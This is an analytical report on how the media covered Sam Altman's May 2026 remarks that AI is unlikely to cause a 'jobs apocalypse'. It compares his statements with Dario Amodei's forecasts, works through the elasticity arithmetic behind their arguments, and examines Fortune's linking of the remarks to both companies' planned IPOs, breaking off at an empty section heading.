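# How the media received Sam Altman's May 2026 remarks on AI and jobs, and Fortune's link to the IPOs

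## What Altman and Amodei said about jobs before May 2026

On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse" and was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office work. The press and the industry use "jobs apocalypse" to mean a rapid, economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. The same day, the American business magazine Fortune reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, were walking back their warnings about job losses while both companies prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The dispute that followed was about motive, because an honest change of mind would have sounded much like a pitch to investors, and it was unclear how far either man had changed his position.

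Altman and Amodei both sell the technology whose effect on work they forecast. Altman was running Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known start-up programme, when he, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He became its chief executive in 2019. OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise capital, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei worked under Altman as OpenAI's vice-president of research before leaving to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

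### Altman's record

In *The Software Revolution*, a 2015 post on his blog, Altman predicted that software would "create wealth but destroy jobs", as technology usually does. He added that people "will probably find new things to do to satisfy limitless human demand", but he put more emphasis on the lost jobs. He thought the Industrial Revolution, whose machines needed huge numbers of people to run them, was an anomaly that had led everyone to expect too much. He also thought that software by itself would do nothing good for median wages, and that finding new jobs for billions of people was a good idea but "obviously very hard".

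Altman was also pessimistic in a talk at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club, given after OpenAI was founded but while he was still president of Y Combinator. According to Business Insider's *A top Silicon Valley investor predicts robots will change our economy*, he warned that virtually no jobs were safe (the outlet's words) and called the possible wave of unemployment a "problem that we're helping to create".

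By 2023 Altman's emphasis had shifted. In India that June, he conceded that "some jobs will go away" but argued that the world wanted far more software than it was getting (Fortune, 2023). He said that even if AI made every developer three times more efficient overnight, the extra output would not come close to meeting demand, which implies that higher productivity need not reduce the number of programmers.

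Altman's bluntest statement about jobs comes from the same period. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile published in The Atlantic in July 2023, Ross Andersen asks whether AI will assist knowledge workers or replace them. Altman complains about people in the field who pretend that "no one is ever going to be replaced", and then says, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." Andersen also reports that Altman imagined far better jobs replacing the old ones ("I don't think we'll want to go back"). Altman admitted that he did not know what they would be, but offered teaching as an example of work for which people would always prefer a human. When Fortune (2024) reused the "full stop" quotation a year later, it did not follow it with his prediction of better jobs. Its next paragraph turned to the worries of Jeff Maggioncalda, an executive at the online-learning company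 Coursera.

Altman also told Andersen that he would raise whatever money OpenAI needed but would not take the company public, citing advice he had once heard about never handing a company to "cokeheads on Wall Street". A planned share sale is therefore unlikely to have shaped what he said about jobs in 2023, including the reassuring parts.

In 2025 Altman again paired predictions of disruption with reassurance. On Adam Grant's psychology podcast Re:Thinking, on 6 January, he said he expected the whole economy to transform eventually but added, "We always find new jobs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In June, in a blog post titled "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote of "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away" (quoted in NE Herald). In the same sentence, he wrote that the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before. He hoped that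 the jobs of the far future would look "very fake" to people today, much as present-day office work would look to a subsistence farmer.

That June, Altman said on Uncapped, a podcast hosted by his brother Jack, that AI could do problems he would expect "an expert PhD in my field to do". The remark is weaker evidence of his views on jobs than it may look, because it is about what AI can do. The link to jobs came from Fortune (2025), which set the remark beside Amodei's warning and Amazon's planned job cuts, and asked what work would be left for new graduates.

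The fullest account of what Altman believed is in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), which records his remarks of 22 July 2025. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked him about the labour market. Altman first answered that no one knows, because the system is too complex and the technology too new. He then made the well-known remark that "entire classes of jobs will go away", and added that "entirely new classes of jobs" would come and that the overall change would probably look like most of history.

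Later Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked Altman which areas he had in mind. Altman said some areas, such as customer support, were "totally, totally gone", and that anyone phoning a company's support line would be talking to an AI, "and that's fine". He thought ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but he would not trust his own health to it without a doctor involved, and he thought most people felt the same way. He said programmers had become ten times more productive while their salaries rose, because the world wanted a hundred or perhaps a thousand times more software. Physical work, he said, would stay with humans until a wave of robots arrived "in another three to seven years".

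The programming case depends entirely on that guess about demand. If each programmer produces ten times as much, the number of programmers holds steady only if the world buys ten times as much software. If it buys a hundred times as much, it needs ten times as many programmers, and if it buys five times as much, it needs half as many. Altman gave no evidence for the hundredfold figure. He believed more generally that the world is short of labour, and gave the hour people spend in a doctor's waiting room as an example.

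Altman again combined a prediction of job losses with optimism in a podcast appearance that Fortune covered in August 2025 in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He said some classes of jobs would "totally go away", but that he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history" if he were graduating at that moment.

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Altman told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing" going on, meaning that companies were blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. He said he did not know the exact percentage, and he thought there was also "some real displacement by AI" (Fortune, 2026). In another part of the interview, reported in Odisha Bytes' *Some Firms Using AI As Excuse For Lay Offs* (2026), he expected people to find new kinds of jobs, as in every technological revolution,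 but also expected the real impact of AI doing jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

A month later, at a summit held by the asset manager BlackRock, he sounded darker. "The next few years are going to be a painful adjustment," he said, with "very intense and uncomfortable debates" about how to reshape society. He suggested that GDP might plummet in a world of permanently falling prices. Fortune (2026), which reported these remarks, also recalled that in December he had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer". The BlackRock remarks came about eleven weeks before Sydney and are the best evidence that he changed his tone in the spring of 2026. The change concerned only the near term, since he had already been confident about the long term for years.

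Altman never made a testable forecast about jobs. He was more specific about software costs, suggesting at the Federal Reserve that an application which cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents in 2030. On employment, he gave no share of jobs, no unemployment rate and, except for robots, no timeframe more specific than "the next few years". His claim about customer support came closest to being testable, but it had no date. His phrase "delighted to be wrong" is therefore slightly puzzling, since he had given no figure for entry-level office work that could have been wrong. He may have meant a private expectation, or the general message of remarks like the one about painful adjustment.

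### Amodei's forecast

Amodei did give numbers, in an interview that the news site Axios ran on 28 May 2025 under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% "in the next one to five years". Entry-level white-collar jobs are the junior office jobs that graduates take first, and the article names technology, finance, law and consulting as the fields most at risk. Such jobs are a fraction of all office jobs, so any retelling that drops "entry-level" greatly overstates his claim.

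Axios printed those widely repeated figures without quotation marks, as a paraphrase of Amodei. The closest thing in his own words is a scenario in which cancer is cured, the budget is balanced and the economy grows by 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this one very possible outcome among those he had in mind. The interview is therefore good evidence of the scale of job loss he was thinking of, but weaker evidence of how sure he was, because the "could" in the paraphrase may be his or the reporters'.

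Counted from the interview's publication, Amodei's forecast of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Altman spoke in Sydney two days before the interview's first anniversary, so the forecast could not yet have been proved wrong.

Amodei said companies were mostly using AI to help people do their jobs, but he expected them to shift to having it do the jobs instead, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios attributes to "Amodei and others" a sequence in which employers first stop opening new posts, then stop filling vacancies, and only then replace existing staff. If that is right, the early signs would appear in hiring rather than layoffs. He suggested a "token tax" as a remedy, under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution, and said this was obviously not in his economic interest.

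Many people suspected Amodei's motives even then. He quoted the critics' usual reply, "You're just hyping it up," and Axios noted the irony that he had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting what his models could do. So sceptics were linking his warnings to marketing a year before Fortune linked his softer tone to an IPO. Both suspicions could be correct, but commercial interest is a weak explanation if it accounts equally well for the warning and for its withdrawal.

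OpenAI's leaders disputed the figure within about a month. In June 2025, at a live recording of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Altman, who was on stage with him, granted that whole categories of jobs might disappear and that this would be painful. But he rejected the idea that half of jobs could go within a few years, arguing that society has too much inertia to change that fast. Axios had already cast him as the optimist in its May article, citing his essay from the previous September in which a lamplighter marvels at the prosperity of the present. Altman was therefore publicly arguing the hopeful side against Amodei by mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he softened his warnings because OpenAI was about to go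 public.

### The January 2026 essay

Amodei repeated his forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. A week later he published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he recalls predicting that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years (Amodei, 2026). Another sentence, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted, is firmer: AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

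Amodei's forecast has a number and a date, and is far more definite than anything of Altman's, but two fair-minded people could still disagree in 2030 about whether it had come true. "Could" and "will" are different claims, and so are "displace" and "disrupt", since a job that AI has changed beyond recognition is disrupted even if somebody still does it. It is also unclear whether the forecast period had restarted, which would move the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031. The essay opens with a general caveat that nothing in it should communicate "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to reconcile with "will". Its section on labour does not repeat the unemployment figure; the 10% to 20% there is a possible annual rate of economic growth.

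Amodei complained that some readers had missed the time range of his forecast and thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing jobs. He agreed that it probably was not. This is relevant to the later talk of a reversal, because he had already accepted the weak evidence of job losses in early 2026 while keeping his forecast.

Most of the labour section explains why Amodei expected the usual recovery to fail. It first describes that recovery, using farming as an example. Machines make parts of the job more efficient, and farmers earn more. Then machines take over whole parts of it, and the work left for humans becomes more valuable. If machines do 90% of the work, a person can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. Amodei links this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total demand for it. (Jobs are protected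 only if somebody wants the extra output, which is also true for Altman's programmers.) Eventually machines do nearly everything and farm employment collapses, but by then people can work in factories.

Things might go the same way with AI, he wrote, but "I would bet pretty strongly against it". His reasons were these:

- AI is moving much faster than earlier technologies. In two years, models had gone from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Speed alone does not rule out a recovery, he conceded, but it makes the transition more painful.
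- It covers most kinds of thinking at once. Junior work in finance, consulting and law calls for similar general abilities, so a person pushed out of one could normally move to another. If AI takes on all of them together, that exit closes, and AI will also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
- It tends to climb from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top. The people it displaces may then be those with lower intellectual ability in general, which retraining cannot easily change. He feared an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".
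- Its gaps do not last. Jobs often survive a new machine because there is something it cannot do, but AI developers find the weaknesses of each model and train the next one on them, often within months.

The last of these does the most damage to the 90% and 10% argument, because it says that the 10% keeps shrinking.

Amodei took several objections seriously, including that businesses adopt technology slowly. He partly accepted this one, which was why he had forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be disrupted over one to five years, even though he suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist well before the five years were up. But he thought slow adoption "merely" buys time, because start-ups would either help slow companies adopt AI or put them out of business. He doubted that physical work was a safe refuge, given what advanced AI could do for robotics. He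 was less certain about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but did not believe there were enough of them to employ nearly everyone. He also addressed comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. He argued that it fails if AI is thousands of times more productive than humans, because even tiny transaction costs would make trading with them not worthwhile. Even if people could still earn wages, he added, those wages might be very low.

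He left open the possibility that the labour market would eventually adapt, but predicted that the short-term shock would be "unprecedented in size". He proposed measures ranging from better data on displacement to progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and described them as ways to buy time.

In January 2026 Amodei laid out the hopeful argument, including its figures of 90% and 10%, but thought it would probably turn out to be wrong. In May he used the same figures more hopefully, and *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as changing the narrative.

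## What Amodei and Altman said in May 2026

Amodei gave his more hopeful account of jobs at an event for customers. On 5 May 2026 he appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at a livestreamed briefing for executives "leading AI transformation" at large financial institutions (Anthropic's invitation, *The Briefing*). That day Anthropic launched about ten ready-made AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, for tasks such as pitchbooks, credit memos and month-end accounts. Banks give much of this work to junior staff, the group Amodei had thought most at risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*, reported that Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, also described a "staircase of autonomy" leading from basic research help to AI that does a senior analyst's work alone.

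### Amodei's argument and its arithmetic

Amodei said on stage that if you automate 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". In the version that Lichtenberg quoted, he added that "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which makes them ten times as productive. He mentioned Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox in support. They support the argument in different ways, and only Amdahl's law gives a definite answer.

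Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the unchanged part of a process limits how much can be gained by speeding up the rest. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If p is 0.9 and AI does its share instantly, p/s is zero and the whole job becomes 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, times faster. A lawyer who used to spend nine hours of a ten-hour day reviewing documents and one hour advising clients can now advise clients for all ten hours, and so serve ten times as many. That is the maximum gain, and it drops to about 5.3 times if the lawyer has to check the AI's reviews and checking takes a tenth of the time that reviewing took.

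None of this guarantees ten times as many clients. Amodei needed the Jevons paradox for that, with human labour as the resource that becomes more efficient. If AI makes legal advice cheaper to produce, its price should fall, and people who could not afford a lawyer may hire one. The number of lawyers rises only if enough of these people do so. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

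In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist Bessen set out a simple model that connects elasticity to employment. In a competitive industry, the price of a product equals the wage divided by the output of each worker, so if workers produce ten times as much, the price falls to a tenth. If the elasticity, e, stays the same, sales grow by a factor of 10^e. Each worker now produces ten times as much, so the industry needs 10^e/10, or 10^(e−1), times as many workers. The calculation treats AI as free and wages as fixed.

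| Elasticity (e) | Output if AI does 90% of the job | Jobs if AI does 90% | Jobs if AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% of the old number | 1% of the old number |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% of the old number | 10% of the old number |
| 1 | 10 times | same number | same number |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times as many | 10 times as many |

The same technology could therefore remove two-thirds of the jobs in one occupation and triple the number of jobs in another. Better AI makes the effect in each occupation larger but does not change its direction.

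Anthropic charges for Claude, so assuming that AI is free is generous. If each worker still produces ten times as much, but the AI costs a tenth of what the labour for each unit of output used to cost, the price falls only to a fifth of its old level. At an elasticity of 1, sales then rise fivefold and half the jobs disappear. Keeping everyone employed would take an elasticity of about 1.4.

Amodei attributed the argument to two economists, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who are not equally confident about it. In Apollo's *The Jevons Employment Effect from AI* (2026), published a week before the briefing, Slok wrote that "cheaper inputs don't shrink industries" and that AI would increase both productivity and employment. He pointed to falling unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses, but his chart of the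 effect itself is an illustration with no data behind it. (Apollo had also just joined a $1.5 billion venture with Anthropic to install Claude in mid-sized companies.)

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas left the outcome open. He imagined a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each of them make ten. The firm fires nine people if customers still want ten calculators a day, but hires if they want far more at the lower price. So one of Amodei's two authorities had predicted more jobs, and the other had explained what that would depend on.

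Both have some historical support. Bessen found that output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more people. But he also estimated that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton and from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, with a similar decline for cars. His explanation is that many people who want an expensive product can't afford it, so each price cut brings in new buyers until most people have as much as they want. American makers of broadwoven textiles employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes part of the later losses to trade.

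Slok's slogan describes cotton well in 1850 but badly in 1990, which is a problem for a forecast based on a tenfold gain. A service that starts with plenty of unmet demand may no longer have it once the price has fallen by 90%, and nobody knows at what price legal advice or financial analysis would stop attracting new customers.

### Who does the remaining 10%

Amodei also assumes that "everyone" can do the part that is left. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, took up the remark and asked when the last tenth becomes a better job and when the job just shrinks. He sees one hopeful possibility in what he and Avi Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can put more care into strategy, which may be worth a lot because weak strategy can ruin a case however good the paperwork is.

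In their model, which Imas also describes, a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If AI takes over nine of a job's ten equal tasks, the worker can spend ten times as long on the tenth and do it ten times as well. The job's output then rises as long as the AI performs each of its nine tasks at more than only about 77% of the worker's old quality (the ninth root of one-tenth). This assumes that spending ten times as long on a negotiation, for example, makes it ten times better, which is hard to believe. Here the worker gains by doing the same job better, whereas in Amodei's version the worker gets through ten times as much of it. Both could happen, but the worker doesn't have enough hours to achieve both in full.

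*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argued that it matters which tasks AI takes, as well as how many. If AI takes the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so wages rise for those who have it and others drop out of the occupation. If it takes the hardest tasks, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall.

The first of these outcomes is worrying for entry-level white-collar jobs. Junior analysts mostly do the routine part of the work and learn the expert part over several years. If AI takes the routine 90%, a senior lawyer may well expand the other 10% to fill the day, but a new graduate may not yet be able to do that part. The total number of lawyers could then grow while firms hired fewer beginners. Amodei's May 2026 argument is therefore compatible with his May 2025 forecast for entry-level jobs, but it is harder to reconcile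 with the rest of that warning, which extended to other white-collar jobs and to unemployment of 10% to 20%. In *Anthropic’s “The Briefing”*, an analysts' account of the event, Tauschek and Lang were also concerned about beginners, because growth in legal services as a whole does not help a first-year associate whose document review work has gone.

People may not keep the last tenth of the work for long either. Imas points out that automating a task costs money, and that an employer gains much more from automating the final task in a job than from automating one of twenty. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks still needs the employee, but if the same investment automates the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Employers therefore have an unusually strong reason to pay to automate the rest of a job that is already 90% automated. Amodei had given a technical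 reason for the same worry in January, when he wrote that AI developers quickly train away each model's weaknesses. Bessen's model stops applying once the whole job is automated, because more demand for the product no longer creates work for the people who did that job.

Bessen thought that point was some way off. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he was writing in 2018, when he could say that AI "fails miserably" at many human tasks, and his analysis covered only the next ten or twenty years.

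In May 2026, few jobs were close to having 90% of their work done by AI. At the same briefing, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that in roughly half of American jobs people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. He projected that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity over the next decade. That would compound to about 20% more output per hour after ten years, which is a big gain for an economy but far less than tenfold. Amodei was describing what might happen to a job once AI had taken over nearly all of it, and Anthropic's figures show that there could yet be little evidence about such jobs.

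### Amodei's caveat

Amodei qualified the argument almost immediately. He said that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that a system under more strain than usual might produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". Lichtenberg considered this a serious qualification, because the Jevons paradox depends on customers having time to discover the cheaper service, employers to expand and workers to retrain.

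Bessen had rejected a simpler version of the claim about speed. In his model, faster technical change creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. The table above has the same property. But the model compares employment before and after the change and leaves out the transition. Bessen expected that moving people between occupations, and sometimes between cities, could be very disruptive even if total employment stayed high. Amodei's caveat is about this transition. For example, a paralegal who loses a job in 2027 gets little from a boom in legal services in 2032.

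Amodei also said that employers have some control over the result. They can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, but "that requires creativity". He had drawn this distinction in January, when Fortune (2026) quoted his essay on the choice between "cost savings" and "innovation". In the essay, he hoped to steer customers towards innovation but admitted that the market would produce both. A company can choose to do ten times as much only if it can find buyers, so the creativity he had in mind may mostly mean inventing things people do not yet know they want.

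When the discussion turned to a Wall Street Journal report that AI might cause unemployment of 20% to 30%, Amodei said, "I don't think anyone knows." He added that "we need to prepare for the pessimistic case" and should start on policy now, because policy takes two to three years to have an effect. He and Dimon supported government-funded retraining and some wage protection for displaced workers. Dimon suggested the programme America set up for workers hurt by its 1990s trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, then conceded it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

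Amodei did not withdraw his forecast on 5 May, but he gave no new figure for entry-level jobs and no new date. His view of how well an economy copes with job losses had changed, however. In January he had thought the usual recovery unlikely, partly because displaced office workers would have no similar jobs to move to. In May he took nearly the opposite view, saying of the economy, "Things are fungible. They tend to move." He did not explain what had changed his mind.

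The setting may partly explain the milder tone. Tauschek and Lang noticed that Dimon was also milder than usual. He had previously warned that AI "may go too fast for society" and could lead to civil unrest, but he did not mention unrest at the briefing. JPMorgan has been a public company for decades, so an approaching IPO cannot explain his restraint. Both men were talking to people who buy AI for banks.

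### Altman in Sydney

Three weeks later, on 26 May, Altman spoke by video link to Commonwealth Bank's Accelerate AI conference in Sydney, where the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, interviewed him. Altman said OpenAI's forecasts since the launch of ChatGPT had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic consequences.

Altman's main example was entry-level office work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now than has actually happened", and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this". He thought he now better understood why it had not, and was grateful, but said "my intuitions were just off".

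The word "intuitions" suggests that Altman meant a private expectation, which would explain how he could be wrong without having published a forecast. The bank's writers called that expectation something he had "once predicted", and Davies (2026), in *No AI ‘jobs apocalypse’ so far, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, similarly wrote for Euronews that Altman had admitted his previous predictions were incorrect. Both accounts make his reversal look more clear-cut than it was.

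"By now" is also an important qualification, because the job losses Altman had expected in the first three and a half years after ChatGPT may never come, or may come later. His next remarks show that he had not ruled out later losses. He recalled people telling him that he "could have saved the world a lot of fear mongering" and "doom and gloom". He defended himself by saying that at the time he had seen "a real risk we should probably talk about", then added, "and it still may."

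He did not finish the sentence, but he probably meant that the risk may still come true. This was the most cautious thing he said about jobs that day. It also answers the complaint he had just described, since a warning can be reasonable even if the danger does not come when expected. People who call his earlier remarks fearmongering are judging them by what happened over the next few years, which he could not have known at the time.

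Altman was firmer elsewhere in the conversation. "I don't think we're going to have the kind of jobs apocalypse that some ..." he said. He named no company, but the best-known such warning in the industry was Amodei's, and Altman had publicly disputed its figure the previous June. The word "advocate" fits Amodei poorly, because he had forecast mass job losses in the hope that governments would prepare for them, and had proposed taxing companies like his own to pay for the damage. The jibe was also somewhat out of date, since Amodei had talked about jobs expanding three weeks earlier.

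The two statements can both be sincere, since a person may think an outcome unlikely but still possible. Altman gave no probability for it, and Reuters remarked that he "did not cite any jobs numbers". Davies emphasised that Altman had not ruled out disruption and put "so far" in the headline, while Reuters' headline said "unlikely". Both headlines are fair summaries because neither claims that Altman no longer saw any danger.

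### One man's messages and the labour market

Altman gave a personal reason for thinking the jobs picture would be "very different than we thought". He had tried letting AI answer his email and workplace messages on Slack, with replies that included the words "this is Sam's AI". Morrissey's *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, a report for the Australian news agency AAP, adds that the AI also wrote Altman's text messages, and that he found the results "surprisingly dehumanising to watch". He went back to answering at least some of the messages himself. He concluded that "we really do care about our interactions with people", and could not imagine handing this large part of his day to an AI "anytime soon". Reuters reported that the experience had persuaded him that AI would not replace the human interaction many jobs require.

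The experiment is decent evidence about Altman's own job. A chief executive's message is valuable partly because it comes from him. It shows that he has noticed the employee or investor he is writing to, and it commits him to something. They may well feel cheated if software wrote it. This mostly doesn't apply to an entry-level analyst's work, because the person who receives a reconciled ledger or a formatted slide deck wants it to be correct and may never learn who made it.

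Altman's earlier remarks show that the preference for a human has limits. At the Federal Reserve in 2025, he was content for AI to take over customer support, which consists almost entirely of interactions with people. Unless he had changed his mind by May 2026, he already accepted that people will do without a human when they only want a problem fixed. He had also recognized the preference by 2023, when he gave teaching as an example of work for which people would always want a human.

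Even a strong preference for human staff does not guarantee anyone a job, because the person who has the preference is often not the one paying the wages. A bank's customers may all like talking to human staff, but the bank may still decide that they do not like it enough for it to be worth paying for. Altman could drop his AI assistant as soon as it bothered him and lose only his own time, while a manager with a budget to cut also has to consider the money.

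There are better arguments for the survival of office jobs than the one he gave. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay written in reply to Amodei and Imas, argues that demand for human contact is only part of the explanation. Employers buy bundles of tasks, and some bundles are hard to split up. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal liability if it is wrong. AI can fill in the spreadsheets but can't take over any of those duties. Official projections show the number of American accountants and auditors growing by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falling by 6%.

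The essay also describes a customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents, because a routine call can turn delicate without warning and constant handovers cost too much. This supports Altman's conclusion about human interaction better than his inbox does, but it counts against what he said in 2025 about customer support. The essay argues that Amodei is wrong about mass unemployment but accepts that the disruption of junior careers is real. Travel agents show how both can happen. Their numbers have fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com peak, but those who remain earn almost the average private-sector wage, up from 87% of it in 2000.

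A claim about the labour market needs data on many workers, ideally comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure (how much of the work current AI could do or speed up). Even then, it is easy to mistake another cause for the effect of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* covers research in which job postings fell further in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better.

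In July, Fortune (2026) reported McCrory's finding that unemployment among highly exposed workers had not worsened relative to everyone else's, which agrees with Altman's statement that AI had eliminated fewer jobs than he expected. The finding is weaker evidence about graduates looking for a first job, because they have no previous occupation to be classified under, and because employers would stop creating posts before they dismissed anyone, according to the sequence Axios reported in 2025. Figures for 2026 also cannot rule out a jobs apocalypse in 2029.

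Altman gave another explanation in the same conversation. Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) quotes him as saying that although the models were "incredibly smart", economic adoption was "still very early". If companies have barely begun to use AI, one would expect few job losses so far, however people feel about automated messages. Any protection that comes from people's attachment to other people may last, but protection that comes from slow adoption will weaken as adoption speeds up, and OpenAI's business depends on speeding it up. Altman did not say how much weight he gave each explanation, but his confidence about the future makes sense only if attachment to other people accounts for much of the protection.

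He also warned against the "psychologically convenient" belief that the changes were all a long way off. He suggested that today's AI agents fit awkwardly into workplaces because companies push them through channels designed for people, such as chat and email, and he expected agents to get their own channels. That further weakens the lesson of the Slack experiment, because if a firm's agents settle a routine question between themselves, nobody, human or AI, needs to write the message.

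Altman came closest to setting a test in the conversation when he discussed money. He said companies were spending huge amounts on AI and the question was "where is the revenue?" He answered that the technology was still new and that businesses needed a little longer to work out how to use it to run more efficiently and make better products. If people were still asking the same question in a year, he said, "I'd be more concerned." That sets a rough date of May 2027 for judging whether AI pays off financially. Passing that test would not settle the question about jobs, because a company can improve its results by selling more or by employing fewer people. Higher productivity could therefore reduce employment, depending on the elasticities in the table above.

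### The bank's account and Reuters'

Most of what was reported about the Sydney conversation came from Reuters. The insurance trade site Carrier Management, for instance, ran a lightly edited copy of the Reuters story, which should not count as separate confirmation. Morrissey's separate report gives the "jobs apocalypse" remark in nearly the same words as Reuters ("advocate for" instead of "advocate"), so there is little doubt that Altman said it.

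Commonwealth Bank published its own account the same day, focusing on how companies should adopt AI. It includes the scorecard, "delighted to be wrong" and the experiment with messages. It omits the phrase "jobs apocalypse", Altman's memory of being accused of fearmongering, the words "it still may" and his jibe at other AI companies. Someone who read only the bank's version would learn that Altman had been too pessimistic about entry-level jobs, but not that he still saw a risk.

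The bank had reasons to publish only the reassuring half of the remark. Comyn told the conference that he had noticed more uncertainty and anxiety among his own staff, and Reuters listed the bank among employers that had announced AI was replacing some jobs. The bank may also have just wanted an article about management for its business customers, who had come to hear about that subject.

Reuters also left out early adoption and the missing revenue, so Altman's explanation for the surviving jobs seems to rest entirely on human contact. The bank's version has gaps too, but it includes the better reason for thinking that large losses had not happened yet. Readers need both accounts to judge what Altman believed about jobs on 26 May.

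Only Reuters mentioned the share sale. It said OpenAI was preparing to submit a confidential draft of its S-1 in the coming weeks. An S-1 is the registration statement a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an IPO, and the SEC reviews a confidential draft before the public sees it. OpenAI might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. Reuters put this a few paragraphs below the "delighted to be wrong" quote and didn't connect the two.

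## Fortune's article and The Decoder's summary

Fortune linked the remarks to the IPOs, which Reuters had not done. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, published at 4:34 p.m. New York time on 26 May, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that the two chief executives were "admitting they were wrong" about office work. According to the rest of the headline, they were doing so "as they eye blockbuster IPOs".

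"As" can mean "while" or "because", and the article doesn't make clear which is meant. Only one sentence in the body mentions the IPOs, which both companies were reportedly preparing for 2026 at an estimated valuation of $1 trillion each. Nobody quoted in the article says that these plans affected what either man said, and Rogelberg does not argue that they did. The reasons she reports are Altman's experiment with his messages and a growing agreement among executives and economists that cheaper work creates more demand for it. Editors often write headlines, so Rogelberg may not have made the link herself.

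Her evidence that Altman had reversed himself is thin. She contrasts his Sydney remarks with his "June 2025 warnings that entry-level roles were at serious risk", but the remark she quotes from his brother's podcast does not mention entry-level roles. Altman said there that "a lot of jobs will go away", that people had "always been really good at figuring out new things to do", and that he did not believe this would ever run out. Most of that is consistent with what he said in Sydney. On 5 May, Amodei had offered a more hopeful argument and then qualified it, but he had not admitted an error.

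The article also presents a third executive, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, as having been right all along. Six days earlier, Shetti and Biswas (2026) had reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, that Goldman was helping OpenAI draft its IPO prospectus. Since the article's headline hints that money explains the other two executives' optimism, the article could have mentioned that Solomon's bank stood to earn fees from one of the offerings. This would not have proved much about Solomon, who had been saying the same thing since at least late 2025. But Altman can make a similar defence, since he had been predicting new jobs for years.

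### The IPO plans on 26 May

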